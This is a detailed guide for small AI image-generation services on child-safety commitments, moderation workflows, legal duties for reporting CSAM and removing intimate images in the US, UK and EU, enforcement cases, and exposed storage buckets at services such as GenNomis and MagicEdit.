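According to Civitai's account of 2025, the company can change its filters in hours, but its reports to Thorn show that other work waited longer. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, announced child safety principles called Safety by Design. Eleven companies eventually signed up, including Amazon, Google, Civitai, Metaphysic and Invoke.

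The signatories promised to consider child safety when they develop, release and maintain models. Each stage has three more detailed commitments, such as protecting services from abusive use and hosting models responsibly. The three smallest companies agreed to report every three months. Thorn moved all participants to annual reports in 2025 (Thorn, 2025).

Companies report on themselves in a survey, sometimes followed by an interview, and Thorn lists what each one has not yet done. The reports are more useful than ordinary publicity because the companies have to admit to gaps in public.

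| Report | Civitai | Invoke |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 72 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024; no automatic scanning of generated pictures | Not yet reporting |
| October 2024 | No further progress; over 120,000 forbidden prompts | 73 abusive prompts, all reported |
| January 2025 | Now scans everything its hosted models make; 252,511 forbidden prompts | 2,822 abusive prompts, all reported; has replaced its prompt filter |
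| April 2025 | 338,292 prompts sexualising children; still no matching against a verified hash list | 3,302 abusive prompts, all reported; still no scanning of pictures |

The prompt totals run from the date each company joined, so each row includes the one above it.

In the first report, Civitai could not tell Portnoff how many of its 72 CyberTipline reports concerned pictures made on its own servers rather than uploads, or how many abusive models it had removed. Without these counts, a company cannot tell whether its filters are improving.

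By October it had made no further progress, and it told Portnoff that other work had taken priority. Metaphysic had also made none because it was raising money. Both companies had chosen to make these promises publicly and knew that the next report was due within months. In a small firm, the same few people build features, fix faults and talk to investors, so safety work is easy to postpone when nobody outside is demanding it.

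Civitai told Portnoff in January 2025 that it had begun scanning all the output of its hosted models. Its service therefore lacked this check until at least the autumn of 2024, and it generated almost 600 million images and videos that year. It had also started searching its existing collection daily for copies of models it had removed as abusive, whereas previously it had only blocked new uploads of them. Such a search requires no human review, and even a tiny company could easily run one.

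Thorn now recorded no gap between the protections Civitai had promised for its generator and those it had put in place. This shows only that the check existed, because Thorn had not tested how well it worked.

The number of warnings Civitai showed to users rose from over 120,000 in October 2024 to more than 1.26 million in January 2025. A change in when it issued them probably accounts for most of the rise. In October, Civitai issued a warning each time it blocked a prompt. In January, it said it was issuing warnings earlier, before it had established what a user intended.

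Between January and April 2025, the number of abusive prompts grew by a third, but confirmed CSAM items generated by the hosted models rose only from 178 to 191. The figures cannot show whether the prompt filter stopped nearly all the attempts or the new detectors missed abusive pictures.

Elsewhere on Civitai's site, staff confirmed 91 items of CSAM and 242 items of generated CSAM in the year to April 2025. They also found 74 items of CSAM in pictures that users had uploaded to train their own LoRAs. Civitai found these with Hive's tools, file metadata and human review.

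Civitai was already trying to obtain a PhotoDNA licence in July 2024, but in April 2025 it still had no access to a verified hash list. This suggests that small companies, especially those that host sexual content, can wait a long time for a tool even when it is free. By November 2025, Civitai listed Thorn as its partner for detecting CSAM in uploads and generated images.

Pressure from suppliers and journalists produced quicker results than the pledge. Civitai introduced new filters within days of a December 2023 investigation by 404 Media, which quoted leaked Slack chats about images on the service that "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML, which ran the generator, still ended its relationship with Civitai. The payment processors' new categories took only hours to add. The difference is partly technical, since adding a rule is easier than obtaining a licence, but a small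 provider should still give each safety task an owner and a deadline, and make some of the tasks a condition of releasing the next feature.

### Invoke's record

Invoke had no public gallery or community of model makers to supervise, and its staff set aside time every day to review what the prompt filter flagged. The number of abusive prompts Invoke had found rose from 73 in October 2024 to 2,822 in January 2025. Between those dates, it replaced an outside company's filter with its own. Some of the rise may reflect more abuse, but such a large increase suggests that the earlier filter had missed many abusive prompts.

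The new total works out to about 30 reports a day over those months. If each took five minutes to check and send, they would have taken one person two and a half hours a day. Invoke also found that requiring users to confirm an email address reduced fake accounts, which saves moderators from banning the same person repeatedly.

Invoke said that by January 2025 it had invested $224,000 in researching and developing protective tools, up from $100,000 in October. It had still not started checking uploads against known CSAM, although free tools for this exist. Staff time may make up much of the $224,000, but a small company would usually do better to install the standard checks before building its own tools.

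### What to review first

When reports arrive faster than staff can handle them, the order of review matters more than the average speed. Suppose a team receives 1,600 reports a day and can handle 95 per cent of them. The backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches about 29,000 after a year. If the team reviews reports in order of arrival, each new report will then wait about 19 days, and one concerning a child will wait as long as one about a mislabelled landscape.

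The urgent cases are few enough to go first. In the year to April 2025 Civitai received 13,156 reports about models that users linked to child sexual abuse or exploitation, about 36 a day. That is less than 2 per cent of the number of user reports it received overall. A small service could use an order like this:

| Priority | Case | Immediate action | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suspected CSAM, or a sign that a child is in danger | Hide it from everyone and freeze the account | As soon as a trained person is available, at weekends too |
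| 2 | Sexual image of a real person | Hide it after one report | Within a day |
| 3 | Model or LoRA that appears built for either | Stop downloads and generation | Within a day |
| 4 | Appeal against a ban | None | Within a few days |
| 5 | Wrong ratings, spam and minor breaches | Hide it only after several reports | In batches, with help from volunteers |

If a single report is enough to hide a picture, a user can silence a rival by reporting everything the rival publishes. For lower-priority problems, the provider can wait for several reports and give less weight to people whose earlier reports were unfounded. For suspected CSAM, it should hide the picture after one report, even though some harmless pictures may be hidden for a few hours.

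The reporting form also affects the workload. Civitai asks people who report a model to provide evidence, such as timestamps and metadata, that the offending picture came from it. This saves moderators from investigating guesses. But a woman who finds a picture of herself may not know which model made it, so she needs a shorter form that asks only for a link and an explanation.

Bluesky has moderators on duty around the clock, including specialists in child safety. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works 40. A three-person company can instead have its filter hold suspicious pictures overnight and keep one person on call for the most serious alerts. If the filter fails at night, the service should stop generating pictures until someone repairs it.

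Borderline cases take more time than clear ones. Civitai sends them to senior moderators and discusses them in team sessions to keep decisions consistent. In a company with two moderators, a shared log of difficult decisions serves the same purpose. Each entry needs only a description and the reason for the decision, and should never contain a copy of a suspected abusive picture.

### Appeals

A team that relies on software to moderate will sometimes punish people who have done nothing wrong. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes users who wrongly lost their Facebook and Instagram accounts and often found that another AI system handled their appeals. A second check by similar software may repeat the first one's error.

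The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, has argued since 2020 that automated moderation should be transparent and easy to appeal. Its article *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) accepts that the practice will continue. EFF also cites a 2025 declaration by free-expression officials from the United Nations and three regional organisations, who warned that AI moderation can remove too much content and discriminate. A classifier that misreads an artist's style or subject may remove their work repeatedly.

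Generation services often explain their rules better than their appeals process. In *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of 14 online AI tools and found them usually vague about how users could challenge a decision. In Reddit discussions, users complained about wrongful refusals and the lack of help afterwards.

Civitai moved its appeals to a form on its own site in October 2026. Banned users now see an appeal box on the ban screen, and owners of removed models get a link to appeal the removal. A small provider could build the same thing in a day or two.

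Appeals need not take much time. Civitai banned an average of 48 accounts a day in 2024. If one in ten of those users appealed and each appeal took ten minutes, appeals would take less than an hour a day. Someone other than the original moderator should decide each appeal, which is possible even in a company of two. If the ban concerned suspected CSAM, the account should stay closed during the appeal, and the appeal page must not show the image again.

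Moderators can also use overturned decisions to find faulty filters. If they reverse a third of the bans a rule caused, the rule needs rewriting. A low number of appeals is weaker evidence that the rules work, because many people will leave for another service instead of appealing.

### Review tools

Moderators need a screen that shows the reported item beside its prompt and the user's history, and records each decision. A very small service can start with a database table and a private web page. Email and ordinary chat are fine for complaints about spam, but staff must not use them for suspected CSAM, because every message puts more copies of the material on other companies' servers.

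ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit launched in 2025 with support from companies including Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox, offers free alternatives to commercial moderation software. Its review console, Coop, sorts cases into queues for moderators to decide. Osprey, which Discord built for its own use, applies rules to users' activity and could, for example, flag a group of new accounts that all send similar prompts. Both tools are open source, and a provider can run them on its own servers.

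OpenAI has released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that checks text against a written policy the provider supplies. Small companies can use it to edit their prompt rules without engineers, just as Civitai's staff edit their image rules. It does not examine images, and running it requires a GPU or a hosting company that offers it.

Free software still takes an engineer's time to install and update. For a service with ten reports a day, Osprey would probably take more work than it saves. Coop or a similar tool becomes useful when two or more people share the work and need to avoid reviewing the same case twice.

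### Protecting the people who review

Even a small service exposes someone to images of abuse, and in a two-person company that person may be a founder who never expected to do this work. Repeated exposure can cause intrusive memories, poor sleep and lasting distress. Bluesky began paying for psychological counselling for its moderators in September 2024, well after they had started the work. A small provider should arrange counselling before anyone has to handle a first case.

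The simplest way to protect staff is to have them review fewer images. Mistral AI uses software to remove all images containing nudity from those it collects for training. It does not sort the removed images further, partly so that its staff do not have to look at them. A generation service that bans sexual content can likewise skip human review of most blocked pictures. If its classifier labels a picture sexual with high confidence and detects no sign of a child or a real person, the service can refuse it and let the user appeal.

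When a moderator must look at a picture, the review tool can first show it small, blurred and in black and white. The moderator then reveals only as much as the decision requires. Videos can appear as a few still frames with the sound off. The software should also group near-identical pictures so that a moderator who has judged one does not have to see the rest.

Moderation should not be an unwritten part of another job. Someone hired to answer customers' emails, for example, needs to know about it before taking the job and must be free to refuse it. Short sessions with breaks are better than one long session, and two trained people should share the work so that either can stop for a while.

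Civitai has no office, so its moderators probably review pictures at home. A provider in the same position should require moderators to work in a private room, on a screen that no one else can see. The review tool should keep the pictures on the company's server and prevent downloads, so that no copy remains on an employee's own computer.

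## Handling reports, removal requests and legal duties

When a filter flags a picture or someone complains about one, the provider first has to decide whether it may show a child. If it may, the provider has to report it, preserve the evidence and keep almost everyone from seeing it. If the person is clearly an adult, the priority is to remove the picture quickly and tell whoever complained what happened. Doubtful cases should follow the procedure for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) until a trained person has reviewed them.

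### Suspected CSAM

A small provider can fit the procedure on one page:

1. Make the file unreachable for everyone, including the user who made it, and switch off automatic deletion for that account. A service that clears out old pictures every night would otherwise destroy the evidence.
2. Have one trained person look at as little as the decision requires, and record whether they opened the file.
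3. Suspend the account without deleting it. Tell the user only that they broke the rules, because news of a report could prompt them to destroy evidence at home.
4. Report to NCMEC if the company is American. Companies elsewhere can go to the police or a national hotline, such as the IWF in Britain. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, call the police first.
5. Move the file and the related records to restricted storage, and set a date for deleting them.

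American law requires providers to report an apparent offence "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of it, according to Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. The duty applies to companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which very probably includes a generator with no public gallery. It covers generated pictures that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child or that alter a picture of an identifiable child. It doesn't cover drawings, but these may still be illegal under the obscenity law, and providers can report them voluntarily.

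Providers do not have to search for CSAM, according to the summary in *Title 18, §2258A*, so a company that never looks will rarely have anything to report. But a company that knows of CSAM and deliberately fails to report it faces a fine of up to $600,000 for a first offence and $850,000 for a repeat. For services with at least 100 million monthly users, the limits are $850,000 and $1 million. The reduction for smaller services is modest, and $600,000 is still at least 16 times what OpenDream earned in a year.

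It is less clear whether a provider must report prompts that a filter has refused. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) separates what a provider "shall" report from what it "may" report, and the optional category covers offences that appear to be planned or imminent. But an attempt to make CSAM can also be a crime, so a refused prompt could belong in either category. A provider that reports every abusive prompt, as Invoke did, doesn't need to settle the legal question, but it should have a person read each prompt first.

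### What a useful report contains

The law leaves most of the contents of a report to the company, and many reports, including more than half of Invoke's in 2025, do not even show where the offence took place. A generation service can usually supply:

- the file, and a note of whether an employee opened it and whether the public could see it;
- the full prompt and any photo the user uploaded with it;
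- the account's email address and any other details that identify the user;
- the internet address the user connected from, with the date, time and time zone;
- earlier attempts by the same account.

The time matters because internet companies reassign addresses, so an address alone may point to the wrong household.

The report should also explain how AI was involved, which takes more than ticking NCMEC's "Generative AI" checkbox. The service can add one sentence stating whether its model made the picture from text alone, made it from an uploaded photo, or played no part because the user uploaded the finished file. An investigator would respond differently to each. A picture made from text may show no real child, while one made from a photo of a schoolgirl has a victim whom the offender may know. An uploaded file may be a recording of abuse that is still going on.

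Staff should label files from the server's records rather than guess from how the picture looks, because a wrong label can mislead the police. Records showing that the service's own model produced the file are much stronger evidence than an analyst's opinion.

### Preserving evidence

A company that reports material to the CyberTipline must preserve that material for one year. The U.S. Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024) extended this period from 90 days. The company must store the material securely, limit who can open it and follow the cybersecurity guidance of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

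The duty extends to other files that are easy to reach and help explain the reported material or the person behind it. For a generator, that means the prompts, the source photo and other pictures from the same series. The duty does not allow the company to build a collection for testing its filters. The law allows longer storage to help prevent child exploitation, but a small provider has little reason to do this unless the police ask. It should delete the material when the year ends and record the deletion.

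Possessing CSAM is normally a crime, so carrying out these duties would be legally risky without some protection. Counsel Stack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* bars lawsuits and criminal charges that arise from reporting or preserving the material, and it protects employees as well as the company. It does not cover intentional misconduct, malice or recklessness. A founder who sends such an image to a friend for a second opinion is not reporting or preserving it and should not expect to be protected.

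### Requests to remove an intimate image

Since 19 May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required the platforms it covers to accept and act on removal requests. A platform has 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The rule applies to both real and AI-generated images. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, enforces this part of the Act.

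In its guidance, the FTC tells platforms to explain the removal process in plain language, put the notice where people will see it and accept requests from people without an account. The last point matters for a generation service because the woman in a faked picture has probably never used the site. The FTC also suggests letting people start a request directly from the picture.

Under the Act, a valid request needs only four things:

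- a signature, which can be electronic, from the person shown or someone acting for them;
- enough information to find the picture;
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that the picture was published without their consent;
- contact details.

A provider should not ask for anything more, such as an identity document, a police report or an unaltered photo for comparison. These would give a small company more sensitive data to protect, and many victims would give up. Staff can check a removal request by opening the link and checking that the picture is intimate and shows an identifiable person. They do not need to establish who made it or why. The form should also ask whether the person was under 18 in the picture. If so, the request goes to the CSAM procedure, and nobody should ask the sender to attach a copy.

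The 48 hours include weekends. If a request arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the provider has until 6 p.m. on Sunday, when a two-person company may have nobody at work. The simplest solution is to have the form hide the picture automatically. Staff can then review it on Monday and restore it if the request was mistaken.

Victims do not have to report each copy. The provider can search its storage for files with the same hash, and should also check for thumbnails and copies on its delivery network, which may stay online after the original is deleted. The legal duty covers only identical copies, but a generator often makes four versions of a picture at once. The job record links them, so staff can remove the other three without waiting for another complaint. They can also add the hashes to the service's own blocklist and, as the FTC suggests, share them with StopNCII or NCMEC's Take It Down.

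The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) recommends giving each request a number and sending the victim status updates. The service should log the time of the request, the link, the decision and the reason for it, the time of removal and any copies found. It can store a hash instead of the picture. These records may decide a later dispute, because the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to a complaint site once the 48-hour removal deadline has passed.

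Violations are easy to detect. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down*, a law firm's guide, points out that officials can look for the required notice on a website. It adds that one complaint can establish a violation if it shows that someone submitted a valid request and the picture stayed up. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, more than OpenDream's revenue for a year.

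### False removal requests

Critics fear that people will use the Take It Down Act to remove lawful pictures they dislike. When Congress passed the bill, EFF objected that it lacked safeguards against bad-faith requests and that 48 hours is rarely enough to establish whether a picture is illegal. Unlike American copyright law, the Act neither makes people liable for knowingly false claims nor lets the uploader contest a removal.

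Platforms also have an incentive to remove pictures. The law protects them from lawsuits over good-faith removals, even of lawful pictures, but they risk a fine if they wrongly keep a picture up. President Trump strengthened the critics' case in March 2025 by telling Congress that he would use the law himself.

One reply is that wrongly leaving a picture up does more harm than wrongly removing one. A provider can restore a removed picture in seconds, but it cannot recall copies of an intimate one that spread while staff were deciding. Another reply is that the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply", which gives some protection to a company that rejects an invalid request and records why. For example, a politician's request to remove a caricature of them in a clown costume is invalid because the picture is not intimate.

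These replies are stronger for a generation service than for a news site or a social network, where a false request might suppress reporting for two crucial days. The critics are still right that the Act does nothing to help uploaders whose pictures are removed. A provider can help them by notifying them, letting them appeal and giving less weight to requests from anyone who has repeatedly made false ones. It should never give the requester's contact details to the uploader, who may be the abuser.

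### Does the Act reach a private generator?

The Act's definition of a covered platform determines whether it applies to a generator that shows each user only their own pictures. The service must be open to the public, as almost every generator is. It must also either primarily provide a forum for user-generated content or publish, host or make available NCII in the regular course of its business.

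A private generator is hard to describe as a forum, since its users cannot see or answer one another. The removal duty also applies to pictures "published" on the platform, and a file that only its maker can open has arguably not been published. However, the FTC's list of covered services includes messaging, so privacy alone does not exempt a service from the Act. A private generator still differs from a messaging service, because it returns a picture to the person who asked for it rather than sending it to someone else.

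A service can meet the second condition without having a forum. A nudify app makes intimate pictures of real people available to its customers every day, so it probably qualifies even without a gallery, although it could dispute that it "published" them. An art generator that produces one such picture because its filter failed does not do so in the regular course of business.

An ordinary private generator is therefore probably outside the removal duty. Adding a single feature, such as public links to pictures, comments or a gallery, can bring it under the duty. The company could still argue that it is primarily a tool and not a forum, but it would risk $53,088 if that argument failed. A private service should accept removal requests anyway, because a form and a log take a few days to set up.

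A service's small size does not exempt it from the Take It Down Act, because the Act's definition of a covered platform has no threshold for staff, users or revenue. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline for Take It Down Act Compliance* notes that broadband and email providers are excluded but nonprofit organisations are covered.

### Duties in the United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 mainly regulates services on which users can encounter one another's content. This normally includes sites with a public gallery or user-made models. The Act applies wherever the company is based, if the service has sufficient links with the UK. For private tools, the best guide is Ofcom's position on chatbots, which the law firm Osborne Clarke describes in *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026). A chatbot is outside the Act if users interact only with it, it does not search multiple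 websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography.

By the same reasoning, a private image generator that blocks sexual content is probably outside the Act for now. If it allows pornography, it has to check that its users are adults. Ministers can now extend the Act's duties to "AI services", so a private generator could come within its scope even if its service stays the same.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires regulated services with user content and search services to remove reported intimate images within 48 hours. Ofcom plans to consult by the end of 2026 on updating its codes of practice to match, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Opens Enforcement Push on Illegal Intimate Images & AI Deepfakes* (2026). Failing to comply with a formal Ofcom decision that requires the removal of such images is a crime.

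Two further offences in the 2026 Act concern the tools themselves and apply whether or not a service has a gallery. One covers tools made or adapted for creating CSAM. It applies to companies, and a director or manager who consents to the offence or knowingly tolerates it is personally liable. According to the UK government's published text, a site that hosts users' models has a defence if it did not know what an uploaded file was and removed it promptly on finding out. A host that leaves a report about a suspicious LoRA unread for weeks will find it harder to argue that it acted promptly.

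The other offence concerns nudification. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes it as making, adapting or supplying a tool or service "that can generate" purported intimate images of a person. Read literally, this would include an art generator that lets users undress people in photos, however it is advertised. Many of the Act's offences did not yet have a start date when the legal training company Datalaw published *Crime and Policing Act 2026 new offences*. A provider with British users should still block sexual output from photos now, because users already commit a crime by making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent. That offence took effect on 6 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences*.

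Size affects some British duties but not others. Ofcom's codes recommend more measures for large or high-risk services, and a small company can be high-risk. Ofcom extended its measure on hash matching for CSAM to smaller file-hosting services because offenders are particularly likely to use them. Since 30 September 2026, its codes have also recommended hash matching for intimate images on certain services. Rules that Ofcom finalised in November 2026 would require every platform with user-shared content, however small, to permanently ban adults who share CSAM. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that they would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Only large platforms would have to look for previously unseen CSAM.

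### Duties in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to companies that store files for users in the EU, including companies based elsewhere. A private generator stores its users' uploads, so it is probably covered as a host. It is less clear whether a picture made by the model counts as information the user provided. If the service also displays users' pictures to the public, it may count as an online platform, which has more duties.

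The EU's Digital Services Act requires every host, regardless of size, to offer an electronic way to report illegal content (Article 16), give affected users reasons for removing content or closing an account (Article 17) and tell the authorities about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety (Article 18). The Act's preamble gives child sexual abuse as an example. Hosts must deal with reports in a "timely" manner, but the Act sets no 48-hour limit. A company with no office in the EU must also appoint a legal representative there, which may be a heavier burden for a tiny firm than setting up the reporting system.

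Companies with fewer than 50 staff and annual turnover or assets of no more than €10 million, which include nearly every small provider, are exempt from most of the extra duties for platforms, such as running a formal internal complaints system. They also do not have to publish yearly transparency reports.

The EU's ban on nudification apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It also covers AI-generated CSAM. The Digital Omnibus amendment added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and postponed other parts of that law. An art generator that will undress people on request may fall under the ban even if its advertising is innocent.

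The AI Act reduces the maximum fine for small companies but does not exempt them from its prohibitions. The maximum for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. A small provider with a turnover of €500,000 would therefore pay at most €35,000. The maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, even for small companies.

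| Law | Private generator that blocks sexual content | Service with a public gallery or users' models | Relief for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report CSAM | Very probably covered | Covered | Lower maximum fine |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Probably not covered | Covered if it is primarily a forum | None |
| UK Online Safety Act | Probably not covered | Normally covered | Some measures apply only to large or high-risk services |
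| UK offences for abusive image generators | No exemption for private services | No exemption for public ones | None |
| EU Digital Services Act | Probably covered as a host | Covered, often as a platform | Exempt from most platform duties |
| EU ban on nudification | No exemption for private services | No exemption for public ones | Lower maximum fine |

### Enforcement so far

In August 2024, San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu brought the most extensive case against generation services, suing the operators of 16 heavily visited nudify sites on behalf of the people of California. One company, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and accepted a permanent ban on running such sites, according to his office's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). Briver's sites had let users make sexual images of children as well as adults.

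By February 2026 a second defendant had settled, and Chiu expected to win at least three default judgments. He told Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, that his office was still trying to deliver the court papers to another defendant. Eleven sites had shut down "at least in California", so some may still be serving customers elsewhere. Chiu's office has since written to Apple and Google about nudify apps in their stores.

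Some of the sites went offline because the companies that manage web addresses cooperated with Chiu's office. Their cooperation can work when an operator hides abroad and ignores the court, whereas a default judgment against a company with no American assets may bring in no money.

Britain's regulator, Ofcom, also fined Itai Tech, one of the companies facing a default judgment in California. The fines were £50,000 for having no effective age checks on its nudify site and £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The larger fine was for letting children reach pornography, not for making sexual images of people without their consent. Ofcom was somewhat more lenient because the company had blocked British users soon after the investigation began.

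A service can easily escape a country's regulator by blocking users there. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that Ofcom can seek a court order against a site's suppliers or its British access only while the site is breaking the rules. An unpaid fine alone is not enough. Griffiths asked for both limits to be lifted, since a site that has blocked British users can easily let them back in.

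Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on intimate images in September 2026, concentrating on hash matching. By late October it had contacted 25 high-risk services and begun investigating the providers of two adult sites, which it did not name. According to its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), Ofcom will next contact smaller high-risk services and offer them help with the technology.

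The FTC's early steps under the Take It Down Act were to send warning letters to a dozen websites in May 2026 and to set up a complaint site. Prosecutors have moved faster against people who publish the images. In *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, Cole (2026) reports that James Strahler, the first person sentenced under the Act's criminal provisions, received 15 years for crimes that included making threats and using both real and generated images. Strahler was an individual offender, so his case gives little indication of how courts will treat a provider.

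Other authorities have acted against websites that publish fakes. The US Justice Department seized several domains in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). In September, Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg announced the seizure of 12 more. These showed about 1,200 people, according to gen-ai.news' *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* (2026). Seizing a domain removes a site's address but does not delete its files, and the owners may open another site.

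State attorneys general can use a newer kind of law, a ban on nudification technology, but its limits are unsettled. Minnesota has passed such a ban, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Mike Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, considers the law far too broad. He points out that it covers pictures of the inner thigh and applies even to consensual images. In September a judge ruled against xAI, partly because the company had waited almost three months to sue. The free-speech objection therefore remains unresolved, and legal experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) expected similar challenges to Chiu's suit.

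Nearly all these cases concern businesses that mainly made or published sexual fakes. A legitimate art generator with a faulty filter is a less obvious target, but it has more to lose. Unlike many nudify sites, it can't ignore a fine, because it has a named owner, a bank account and customers in several countries.

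## Securing stored images and responding to a leak

Providers build up large stores of private images when they preserve evidence, let customers return to old pictures, or neglect to delete files. Several generation services have left these stores online without a password, so anyone with the address could browse them. In the best-documented cases, an outsider discovered the exposure before the operator did.

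### How storage ends up open

Most services keep their pictures in a bucket, a large folder on a cloud company's servers with its own web address. When a job finishes, the provider's server saves the picture to the bucket, and the customer's browser has to fetch it from there. The quickest way to allow this is to let everyone read the bucket, after which the pictures load and the product looks finished.

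Customers still have to log in, and the app shows them only their own pictures. But the login doesn't protect the storage bucket itself. Anyone viewing a page can use the browser's ordinary tools to find the storage address of any picture on it. Long random file names make the addresses of other people's pictures hard to guess, but they don't help if the bucket also lets strangers list its contents.

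Amazon has blocked public access to new storage buckets by default since April 2023, so a developer usually has to change the settings deliberately to make one public. They may do this for convenience during testing and forget to change the settings back.

### GenNomis

GenNomis was a South Korean site that generated "unrestricted" images from text, swapped faces and ran a marketplace for the results. In March 2025, security researcher Jeremiah Fowler found an Amazon storage bucket bearing its name that had no password or encryption. In *Thousands of AI & DeepFake Images Exposed on Nudify Service Data Breach*, Fowler (2025) reports that the bucket held 93,485 files totalling 47.8 gigabytes. Some were images, and others were text files that recorded users' prompts and linked to the resulting images.

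Nearly all the images in the limited sample Fowler examined were explicit. Some appeared to show very young children, and others depicted female celebrities as children. He also found ordinary photos of people, which users had probably uploaded for face swaps. The files he opened linked prompts to images, but he saw no names or account details linking them to customers.

GenNomis banned explicit images of children in its guidelines and threatened to close offenders' accounts. Fowler could not tell whether the company had closed any accounts, or whether users could see the pictures he found. A filter may have withheld some of them. But a service that withholds a picture and leaves the file in ordinary storage still has CSAM on its servers, and at GenNomis anyone could have downloaded it.

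Fowler reported the bucket two days after finding it, according to The Register's *GenAI website goes dark after explicit fakes exposed* (2025). The operator closed it at once but never answered him. Someone may have been changing the storage already, because a folder of face swaps had disappeared before he sent his notice. Wilkins notes in *AI Startup Deletes Entire Website After Researcher Finds Something Disgusting There* that the websites of GenNomis and its parent company, AI-NOMIS, went offline hours after a Wired reporter asked for comment, and the database disappeared too.

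Fowler could not determine how long the bucket had been open, whether anyone else had copied it, or whether GenNomis or a contractor ran it. It is also unclear whether the police received any of the apparent CSAM before the database disappeared.

### MagicEdit and DreamPal

Seven months later, Fowler found a much larger collection, 1,099,985 images and videos in an unprotected database, described in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images Including DeepFakes* (2025). SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes* reports that several image generators used the server, including MagicEdit and DreamPal.

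Nearly everything in Fowler's sample was pornographic, and some of it appeared to show children. Users had put the faces of adults and young people on generated bodies. SAN's headline overstates this evidence, because Fowler again saw a limited sample and did not say how large it was or how he chose it. The count of 1.1 million files is reliable, but nobody has published a count of the sexual ones.

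MagicEdit's terms allowed it to close accounts for pornographic content, while its App Store page warned adults to expect sexual material. Fowler found nothing in the terms that expressly covered images of minors or of people who had not consented. The omission suggests that nobody had planned for this kind of abuse, though a written ban would not have been enough, since GenNomis had one. MagicEdit's privacy policy also promised not to save users' faces to the cloud, but the database contained what looked like unaltered photos of real people.

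Unclear ownership made it hard to know whom to warn. According to BeyondMachines' *AI Image generator MagicEdit leaks over 1 million images, mostly explicit*, watermarks on the images pointed to a marketing company called SocialBook, Apple's store listed BoostInsider as the developer, and a third company, DreamX, then said it operated both products. SocialBook denied any involvement in running the database. Fowler wrote to SocialBook and MagicEdit and reported the material to NCMEC.

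This time the database was closed, and he got a reply promising "a full investigation into the scope of the exposure". DreamX hired outside lawyers and told Wired that it did not tolerate CSAM. Both websites then showed notices that they had suspended their services as part of a wider restructuring, and the apps disappeared from Apple's and Google's stores. Google had already removed MagicEdit once that year over sexual content.

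Fowler did not learn how long the database had been open or who else had seen it. The number of real people in the pictures is also unknown, and none of these accounts includes findings from DreamX's investigation.

### The Video AI Art Generator app

The developer of an ordinary photo app can make the same mistake. Video AI Art Generator & Maker, which gave users' photos and videos cinematic makeovers, had more than 500,000 downloads from Google's store. Researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, found the app's Google Cloud bucket open to anyone. PetaPixel's *AI Image App Leaks 1.5 Million User-Generated Photos* (2026) describes what the bucket contained.

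| Type of file | Number |
|---|---|
| Photos uploaded by users | over 1.5 million |
| Videos uploaded by users | over 385,000 |
| Generated images | about 2.87 million |
| Generated videos | about 2.87 million |
| Generated audio | over 386,000 |
| All media files | about 8.27 million |

The files took up more than 12 terabytes. They apparently included everything that users had uploaded since the app's launch in June 2023.

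The developer secured the bucket soon after Cybernews contacted it. Researchers linked the app to Codeway, a Turkish company, but TechRadar reported in *Top Android AI photo and video editor exposes nearly two million user images* that it could not find the app on Codeway's website or in Google's store. In early February 2026, another researcher had found that Codeway's chatbot app exposed 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. That app has a claimed 50 million users, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, so Codeway may be too big to count as a small provider, but closing a bucket is no harder for a two-person company.

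Neither PetaPixel nor TechRadar describes what the pictures showed, how long strangers could reach them or whether Codeway told its users.

### How common the mistake is

Secret Desires, an erotic chatbot and image generator, left nearly two million images and videos exposed in 2025, along with some women's names, workplaces and universities. The files became inaccessible about an hour after 404 Media asked about them, according to Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025). Some of the files were pictures the company had kept from a face-swap feature it withdrew earlier that year.

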